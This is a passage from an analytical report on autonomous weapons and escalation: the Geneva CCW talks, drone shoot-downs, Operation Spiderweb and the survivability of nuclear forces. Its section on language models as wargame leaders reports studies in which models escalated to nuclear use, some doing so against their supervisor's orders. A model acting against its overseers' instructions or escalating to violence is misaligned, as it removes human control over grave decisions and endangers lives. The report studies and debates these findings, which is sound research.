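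NSPM-11 has since ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the memorandum, Nguyen and Horowitz link this provision to the Anthropic dispute.

### The Geneva conference

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to negotiating one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push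 and wanted to finish negotiations within a year, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The CCW decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to prevent this. The legal news site Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had asked to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

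The parties told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference. The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The mandate at least commits the United States and Russia to two years of drafting, but either can block the final text, so it is unlikely to ban any weapon they intend to use.

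The talks also leave out much of how armies now use AI. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" because it did not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. He noted that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. That is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals around the clock would each have about 14 minutes per target, and far less if the approvals came in bursts. The daily total shows how an army could attack on a very large scale while formally keeping a person in charge of every decision, though it does not prove that anyone approved targets without thinking.

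### What China, Russia and the United States have promised

China has supported a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018. In a position paper that year, it listed five features of the weapons it would ban, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn and expand their functions beyond what people expected. Hardly any existing weapon has all five. A drone that attacks any truck in an area for half an hour and then crashes would probably fall outside the ban.

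President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China, in its own account, called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control".

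Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, "involved" could mean approving each target or only setting limits before launch. The looser reading would allow every step in the table. In 2024, then-President Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

### Does each step lead to the next?

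The claim that each step makes the next likely is most convincing for the first two. Once a drone carries a camera and a computer that can follow a truck, its makers mainly need new software to let it choose the truck too. But Russia and Ukraine used homing software widely before either was known to use autonomous weapons beyond tests, and Ukraine still officially forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. Pilots can also avoid jamming by controlling drones over fibre-optic cables. An army can therefore stay at the first step for a long time.

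The other steps did not happen in order, so they do not form a chain in which each depends on the one before. Both countries bought drones by the million while people still piloted nearly all of them. One Ukrainian operator can lead five bombers without letting any of them choose a target. Russia was attacking Ukrainian cities with Shaheds in 2022, before onboard target recognition was widely used.

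The steps do make one another more useful. An army with a million drones and too few crews has more reason to let one person launch many, and to let the drones choose targets if that person cannot watch them all. By late 2026 Russia had taken four of the five steps in some form, but with different weapons. Its cheap Molniyas searched for objects near the front, while its long-range Shaheds flew to fixed coordinates. A delegated mass attack on a strategic target would need all of these abilities in one system, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a system.

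### Competitive pressure and commanders' doubts

The main pressure to go further is the fear of falling behind. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. Armies also want to risk fewer of their own people, and drones have no crew to rescue. After Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

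Commanders have their own reasons for caution. An unreliable weapon wastes ammunition, reveals plans and may attack its own side. In May 2026 senior American commanders openly disagreed with Hegseth about how much human control lethal AI systems need, according to Associated Press reporting summarised in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Pentagon's Battlefield AI Dispute Pits Hegseth Against Military Commanders on Human Control* (2026). Commanders can also be prosecuted for unlawful attacks by forces under their control. NSPM-11 may make them more cautious, because it places accountability for AI within the chain of command, so an officer who uses a faulty weapon cannot easily blame the manufacturer.

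Fear of hitting their own troops may affect where commanders use autonomous weapons more than whether they use them. A weapon that cannot reliably tell friend from enemy is least dangerous to a commander's own troops far behind enemy lines, where there are no friendly soldiers but often many civilians. Russia's use of Molniyas over a Ukrainian city fits this pattern, though its commanders may have had other reasons. Legal liability would have to protect civilians in these areas, and it is weakest in armies whose governments do not punish attacks on civilians.

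Doubts about reliability also shrink as the weapons improve. CSIS recommends that American forces gain experience in training and exercises, where mistakes do less harm. France sets a firmer limit by ruling out fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it permits partially autonomous ones under a commander's "appropriate control". Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency told AFP that what such control means in practice depends on the system and the situation. He also expects autonomy to reach the battlefield "very quickly".

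## Escalation through speed, error and cheaper fighting

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can mean more violence, fighting in new places, or both. There are three kinds, which differ in what the people responsible intended:

- **Deliberate escalation.** A government decides to raise the level of fighting. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.
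- **Inadvertent escalation.** Someone acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on the opponent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly brought about American air strikes on the island.
- **Accidental escalation.** Nobody intended the act. For example, a drone with faulty navigation crosses a border and explodes in a village, and the neighbouring country fires back.

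*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), a study of how military officers respond to losing an aircraft, includes both historical cases. The Cuban case matters for autonomous weapons because a small decision by local commanders almost changed the course of the crisis. Software that chooses targets would make many such decisions, and faster.

### When machines react to machines

The classic account of how this could go wrong is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer. They imagine two hostile countries that station drone swarms close to each other during a crisis. Each swarm has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, or the other side may destroy it. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other fires back, and the two countries are fighting before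 anyone understands why. Neither country could have discovered the problem in testing, because neither has the other's software.

"When Speed Kills", which Michael Horowitz published in 2019, is another well-known version of this argument. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same subject, autonomous weapons could make crises less stable because they may act faster and because people may have less control over what they do in battle. At an event described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that fears losing within hours might let its commanders act without asking, or decide in haste to use its most powerful weapons.

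The escalation Altmann and Sauer describe requires autonomous weapons that actually fight each other, while the kind Horowitz describes could happen even if the weapons turned out to be slow or unreliable, because it requires only that leaders expect to lose quickly.

There is little evidence for either so far. The autonomous weapons reported from Ukraine attack objects on the ground and do not respond to an opposing swarm. The war with Iran partly tests the fear of sudden defeat. Despite the pace of the American attacks, Iran was still able to strike American bases in July, more than four months after the war began, though a smaller country might collapse faster.

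### The comparison with stock-market crashes

Altmann and Sauer compare their scenario to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which computerised trading played an essential part. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. Some writers therefore call a war that starts this way a "flash war", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions.

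A slower example shows the mechanism more clearly. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers had left their pricing to software. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first one's. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each full round, so it doubled roughly every three rounds.

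The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose country A answers every attack with *a* times the force it received, and country B with *b* times. Each round then multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the exchange escalates if this product is more than one and dies down if it is less. If A always answers with 1.5 times the force it received, B can still make the exchange die down, but only by answering with less than two-thirds of what it receives and so taking more damage than it inflicts.

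This also helps explain why older automatic weapons have been less dangerous. Warships and bases have long had guns and missiles that can fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval. These defenses destroy the incoming missiles, not the forces that launched them, so the opponent has no new attack to respond to.

The comparison with markets only partly holds, because computers can trade the same shares thousands of times a second, while drones have to fly to their targets and can explode only once. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is enough time for an officer to make a telephone call, but only 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. A flash war is therefore mainly a danger where the two sides' weapons are very close together, and it should end when the local weapons run out and people have to decide whether to send more.

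Stopping a war is also harder than stopping a market crash. In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades, whereas deaths in a war cannot be reversed. The pause applied to every trader at once, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can impose one on states. A country could build a pause into its own weapons, for example by making them stop after a few shots, but it would risk losing them to an enemy that had not done the same.

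### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to study these dynamics with human players is a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, which published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In an imagined future, China dominated its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counter its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems, and players could choose how autonomous those systems were.

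The players used these settings to show resolve, giving their machines more or less freedom. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation, in ways that Wong said people had not expected and could not manage. Before the game, her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. But people died in the game too, and Wong said "It was a different game" after the first deaths.

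Perhaps the most worrying finding is that governments might use autonomy as a signal. A government that wants to look determined has a reason to reduce human control just when mistakes are most dangerous. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

But the results come from a single exploratory game. The weapons did not exist, so the outcome depended on assumptions about how they would behave. The game shows that experienced people found this kind of escalation plausible, but it does not show how often it would happen.

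Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to doubt that armed forces would allow such escalation. They want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, particularly when the next step could be nuclear war. He concludes that there are logical arguments on both sides and that no evidence yet settles the matter. His reasons apply best to nuclear weapons, which governments insist on controlling tightly. They are less reassuring about cheap drones, since Russia has already used autonomous ones over a city.

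### When an error looks like an attack

A single autonomous weapon can cause escalation by attacking the wrong target. For example, it may attack a fishing boat that its software has misclassified as a patrol boat. The country that owns the boat, unaware of the error, may conclude that its rival attacked deliberately and retaliate.

How likely a state is to conclude that an attack was deliberate depends on how likely its leaders already thought a deliberate attack was. Suppose a malfunction would cause an attack on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, the victim's leaders may put the chance of a deliberate attack on any given day at one in 10,000. An error is then ten times as likely as a deliberate attack, so they should wait for an explanation. In a crisis, they may put the chance at one in ten, which makes a deliberate attack a hundred times as likely as an error, even though the weapon is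 just as reliable.

Real cases fit this pattern. When Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American fighters, the United States had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack by an ally. Intent was more disputed when roughly 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, which the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly rejected. NATO aircraft shot down several of the drones and the alliance strengthened its eastern defences. Although some suspected that the intrusion was deliberate, NATO did not attack Russia, perhaps partly because the drones had killed nobody.

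In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The incident ended safely because the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust the software too much to question it. Altmann and Sauer add that Cold War officers had time to check, because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

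An autonomous weapon leaves less room for such a check. Petrov could prevent a war because no Soviet weapon had yet left the ground. When a drone chooses its own target, people may learn of a mistake only after the explosion, and then it is the victim who has to show restraint. If the drone sent back no video, the government that launched it may not know what went wrong either, and can't quickly explain the strike convincingly.

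An enemy or a third party could also cause an error on purpose. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, distinguishes this trickery from ordinary false alarms. Leys names another problem after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could likewise attack after a ceasefire, and the other side might see this as bad faith.

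Better records would help with honest mistakes. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry a "glass box" that securely stores what the sensors detected and what any operator ordered. They want it mainly to check compliance with a ban, but it could also help a government prove that an attack was an accident. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about autonomous systems. Both ideas work only if the other side believes what it is told, and it may not, because a government that attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction.

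### When fewer soldiers are at risk

Autonomous weapons could also make leaders more willing to fight. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that these weapons will replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. Fewer of the attacker's soldiers will then die, so its leaders will lose less support at home when they start a war. A powerful country could invade a weak one with little domestic opposition. Two equally strong countries might fight more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

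This argument is unusual because better technology makes the problem worse. A more accurate weapon should reduce mistakes, but the more fully weapons replace soldiers, the fewer lives a country risks by going to war. Even if autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers do, Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the world could be worse off if the number of wars rose enough to outweigh the lives saved in each. They also expect weaker countries to turn to terrorism and assassination, because they could no longer deter an attacker by killing its soldiers. Their main remedy is to require armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

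Altmann and Sauer make a similar point about surprise attacks. Drones keep soldiers out of danger, can be cheap, and are hard to stop in swarms. None of these advantages is new, but together they give a country a strong reason to strike first.

There is decent evidence that force becomes more acceptable when it carries less risk to a country's own forces. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to support operations with drones than with crewed aircraft. However, those drones had pilots on the ground. Most of the added support comes from taking people out of the aircraft, which happened decades ago. Autonomy adds to this effect mainly by letting a government use far more machines with the same number of people.

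The argument is also stronger for raids than for invasions. Russia and Ukraine use millions of drones, yet both have lost enormous numbers of soldiers, largely because the other side has drones too. Drones also cannot easily hold a town, as Anthony King points out, so a leader who wants to conquer territory still has to send people. A week of strikes to punish a neighbour may not require that. Cheap autonomous weapons should therefore tempt governments into limited strikes more than into wars of conquest, although limited strikes may escalate.

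### What officers do after losing a drone

Having no crew on board may also make it easier to hold back. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested this by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis in which an imaginary country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three teams had the same scenario, except that the aircraft was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died.

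| What the team proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that these would be the three crewed-aircraft teams is one in 35, or about 3 per cent. This suggests that the type of aircraft mattered, but Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

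The discussions help explain the difference. Players on a team that had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked where to bury the survivors. An officer on that team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But most of the drone teams worried that doing nothing would encourage further attacks. One planned to send fighter jets with future drones, which would put pilots back in danger and remove the reason for restraint.

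Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft therefore does not seem to depend on anyone dying.

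Both experiments used only American participants, and elected leaders might react differently. Katunia was imaginary and could not retaliate. The lost aircraft was unarmed and remotely piloted, though losing an autonomous drone would probably provoke just as little anger, because it has no crew either. The experiments do not show how people respond when a drone kills someone.

### Real shoot-downs

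Real cases also suggest that states respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, one month before it shot down the crewed jet, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. That is plausible, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. Still, Trump said he had called off air strikes shortly before they were due to begin, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

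Recent cases are more mixed. Restraint over a drone can keep an incident small without settling the underlying dispute. In early February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, and the two governments still held talks in Oman a few days later. But at the end of the month the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in a dispute that went far beyond the drone.

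In March and April 2025 the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven American Reaper drones within about six weeks. The United States was already bombing them, so nobody can tell whether the losses alone would have led to strikes. But the case bears on Lin-Greenberg's concession that repeated losses may eventually provoke a country that would overlook one. The United States agreed to a ceasefire with the Houthis in May, so losing seven drones did not commit it to a longer war.

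### Smaller clashes, but perhaps more of them

In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said that drones also create a moral hazard, because leaders take more risks when they have less to lose. He expects clashes to be more frequent but generally less intense. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. In his 2025 book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A leader can use these smaller steps to avoid a bigger one or to work up to it gradually.

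The overall danger depends on the number of clashes in a decade, *n*, and the probability that each grows into a war, *p*. The expected number of wars is *n* × *p*. Ten clashes with a 2 per cent chance each give an expected 0.2 wars, as do forty with a 0.5 per cent chance each. So if drones made clashes four times as common, each would have to become a quarter as likely to escalate for the danger to stay the same. Nobody has measured *n* or *p*. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that *p* falls when the victim loses only a machine, but they measure a first response, not the chance of war.

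The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how hard the two effects are to separate. India began with missile strikes on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Both countries then used drones on a large scale. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. On 10 May they attacked each other's military bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The drones may have let both governments respond without sending pilots across the border, but they may equally have kept the fighting going until it reached the air bases.

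Most of the evidence for restraint concerns drones used only for surveillance. Autonomous weapons that search for trucks, boats or soldiers are meant to destroy targets that usually have people in or near them. RAND's players became much less relaxed once people had died, and Lin-Greenberg's officers were ready to use force when a crew had been killed. Unarmed or purely defensive drones may therefore help to keep a crisis under control. Armed autonomous drones are more likely to cause the deaths that end restraint, and leaders are just as tempted to start a confrontation with them.

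### Language models as leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players in wargames with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These experiments test the models as leaders or advisers rather than as weapons. The software in a Molniya drone searches for a fuel tank and cannot choose to negotiate. The results matter for governments that might consult a language model in a crisis, but they don't show how a drone swarm would behave.

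*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of countries, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are now long out of date, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer ones. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models that were better at reasoning were not safer.

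In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported much more extreme results from 21 match-ups between three leading models. Each model had to reflect on the situation, forecast its opponent's move and then act. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear attack.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, think commentators have read too much into such figures, because wargames exist to study human judgement and a game between models provides data only about models. They suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

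League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the escalation comes from the design of the games. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries had a long-running border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. If a single instruction can make that much difference, Payne's 95 per cent may partly reflect the rules of his game.

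But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, separately varying whether the model is given a goal and whether it chooses from a list. They also warn that a model may repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation it faces. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

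## When conventional drones threaten nuclear forces

A small drone cannot destroy a city, but it can wreck a parked bomber or a radar. If that bomber or radar is part of a country's nuclear forces, losing it may affect what the government does with its remaining nuclear weapons. Drones could therefore contribute to millions of deaths even if they kill few people directly.

### Second-strike capability

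Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. A country that has it can wait in a crisis, because an enemy gains little by striking first. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, uses the old term "splendid first strike" for an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

Suppose country A has 100 nuclear missiles and believes that 20 must survive an attack to deter country B. If B can destroy 50 of them, A would still have more than enough, so it has no reason to hurry. If B then acquires drones and sensors that could destroy 90, A would be left with only 10.

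A could respond by moving half of its missiles out of their bases. Suppose 60 per cent of the dispersed missiles would survive an attack, compared with 10 per cent of those left behind. A would then keep 35 missiles, which is enough. But B may see the missiles leaving and conclude that A is about to attack. A could also let local officers launch if they lose contact with the capital, so that killing A's leaders would not prevent retaliation. But more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

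The most dangerous response is to fire early. Suppose A's leaders expect 50 million of their own people to die in a nuclear war that A starts. If A's missiles are secure, a first strike by B might kill 55 million, so firing first would reduce A's expected deaths only if its leaders were more than 91 per cent sure of an attack (50 divided by 55). If the missiles are vulnerable, A could do much less to limit the damage after being hit, and 100 million might die, so its leaders would need to be only 50 per cent sure. B can do the same calculation, and the more it fears that A will fire early, the more reason it has to fire first.

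All of this depends on what A believes about B's drones, so they could have this effect even if they would fail in practice.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers at four bases after about 18 months of preparation. Its agents had smuggled small quadcopters into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Russian drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan parked the trucks near the bases. The SBU then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base, in the far east, failed when the truck caught fire.

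Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, and autopilot software kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. Accounts differ on what role AI played. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* says that the drones located and struck targets independently. But Kateryna Bondar, writing for the same think tank, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. The Center for European Policy Analysis found no direct evidence that AI guided the drones in the last part of their flight. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Ukraine trained simple algorithms on images of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums.

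The common claim that AI took over when the connection failed is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it did, it may only have guided the drones to aircraft that pilots had chosen, which would not make them autonomous weapons. There is also no evidence that the drones communicated with one another, so they were probably drones en masse.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) cited figures from a senior NATO official, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gave lower estimates from American officials. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported what independent analysts could see in satellite images and drone footage.

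| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | At least 13 |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Independent analysts | Up to 23 | 15 |

Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the probable losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber. The raid used 117 drones, about ten for each aircraft lost, and at Bondar's price of $600 to $1,000 per drone, they cost no more than $117,000 in total. Russia reported no casualties at the bases where it admitted damage, so deaths per drone, the usual measure of a mass-casualty weapon, do not measure this raid's importance.

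Only the Tu-95MS and the newer Tu-160 count as strategic nuclear bombers, and CSIS estimates that Russia had about 65 of them in that role. Losing seven reduced the number by about 11 per cent. But according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, bombers make up only about a tenth of the roughly 700 missiles and aircraft that carry Russia's deployed strategic warheads, so the raid destroyed about 1 per cent of the total. Even with the newsletter's assumed loss of 20 strategic bombers, the share would be less than 3 per cent. Russia's ability to retaliate depends mainly on submarines and mobile land-based missiles, which the drones did not hit.

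### Russia's doctrine and its response

Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. The 2020 version of its doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

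The official text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), also lists more specific conditions. One is an attack on critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Another is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a mass attack and crossed Russia's border.

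CSIS judged that the raid met the first of these conditions, but this is debatable because losing 1 per cent of its delivery systems would hardly have disrupted Russia's retaliation. The condition about mass attacks did not strictly apply, because the drones took off inside Russia. Ukraine's attacks of November 2026, with more than 1,300 drones in a night, fit that wording much better, and Russia did not respond to them with nuclear weapons either. The doctrine permits nuclear use but does not require it. The president decides, and uncertainty about when and how Russia might respond is one of the doctrine's principles of deterrence.

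President Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg warned that "the risk levels are going way up", because nobody could know how Russia would react to an attack on its nuclear forces (Dhaka Tribune's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation*). President Putin told Trump that Russia would respond. Russia then attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional. According to Foreign Affairs, it did not openly renew its nuclear threats.

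Russia had reacted similarly before. When Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers in 2023, Russia's defence ministry issued only routine statements, according to CSIS. Russia was more threatening when it thought the West was involved. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. Russia's response may therefore depend as much on who it thinks is responsible as on what was hit.

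### How much Russia's restraint proves

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, concludes that analysts have exaggerated the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. Many of them expected an attack on nuclear forces to create overwhelming pressure to use nuclear weapons, but the raid did not. He makes an exception for attacks that could destroy a large part of a country's arsenal.

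The raid is good evidence that escalation is not automatic, but only weak evidence that the risk is small. If every such attack had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, a risk most people would find far too high to accept, there would still be a roughly even chance that 13 attacks would pass without a nuclear war.

It also matters whether the attacker has nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear attack would follow the drones. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russia's leaders would have had to consider whether American missiles were about to arrive. Foreign Affairs notes that Israel made no nuclear threat when Iran targeted its plutonium reactor at Dimona in March 2026, but Iran has no nuclear weapons either.

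Missile Matters adds that bombers are the nuclear forces that Russia least expects to survive a nuclear war. According to the newsletter, Russia would take the loss of a missile submarine in port much more seriously than the loss of bombers.

Restraint after one attack may also encourage others. Attackers who conclude that they can safely hit nuclear forces may choose more important targets next time. *Foreign Affairs* argues that when a country does not carry out its nuclear threats, either the threats stop deterring anyone or its leaders come under "unbearable pressure" to act on them. Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that conventional threats to nuclear forces do not make war inevitable but leave less room for error. Starchak (2025) points out that other countries find it harder to tell how Russia's nuclear forces are developing now that arms-control mechanisms no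 longer work.

A raid like this could also set two other countries against each other. A ballistic missile's path shows where it came from, but a drone launched from a truck near its target leaves no such trail. Ukraine quickly claimed responsibility for its raid, but if a terrorist group or a third country secretly attacked Russian nuclear bases during a crisis between Russia and the United States, Russia might well blame the Americans.

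### Finding mobile missile launchers

A bomber parked at a known base is about the easiest nuclear target. A missile launcher on a truck is much harder to find, because it can leave its base in a crisis and hide. If it averages 40 kilometres an hour, after two hours it could be anywhere within 80 kilometres of the base, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. After three hours the area is about 45,000 square kilometres. The launcher has to use roads or firm ground, which narrows the search, but forests, tunnels and decoys make the search harder.

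The 1991 Gulf War is a discouraging precedent for an attacker trying to destroy mobile missiles from the air. The American-led coalition made about 1,500 air strikes in its hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but a study for the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

Autonomous drones could search more ground than those aircraft did, without a person watching every video feed. But their software would have to recognise the launchers, and Maas and colleagues report an argument that images of such targets are too scarce to train reliable software. Ukraine had Soviet bombers in its own museums, but few countries have an enemy's latest launcher to photograph. This objection is weaker now because image-recognition software needs fewer examples and Russia shows its launchers in public parades, but a launcher under camouflage in a forest looks very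 different from one on parade. Small drones would also have to get within range of the launcher, possibly deep inside a well-defended country.

An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. Suppose a country has 200 mobile missiles and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 in 28,000. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance against each one. By comparison, Operation Spiderweb destroyed about 11 per cent of Russia's strategic bombers, which were parked in the open.

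The calculation assumes that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. An attacker who had stolen a list of every launcher's position might do far better, or fail completely if the list was out of date. But the attacker could hardly test this in advance, and being wrong would bring nuclear retaliation.

### Tracking submarines

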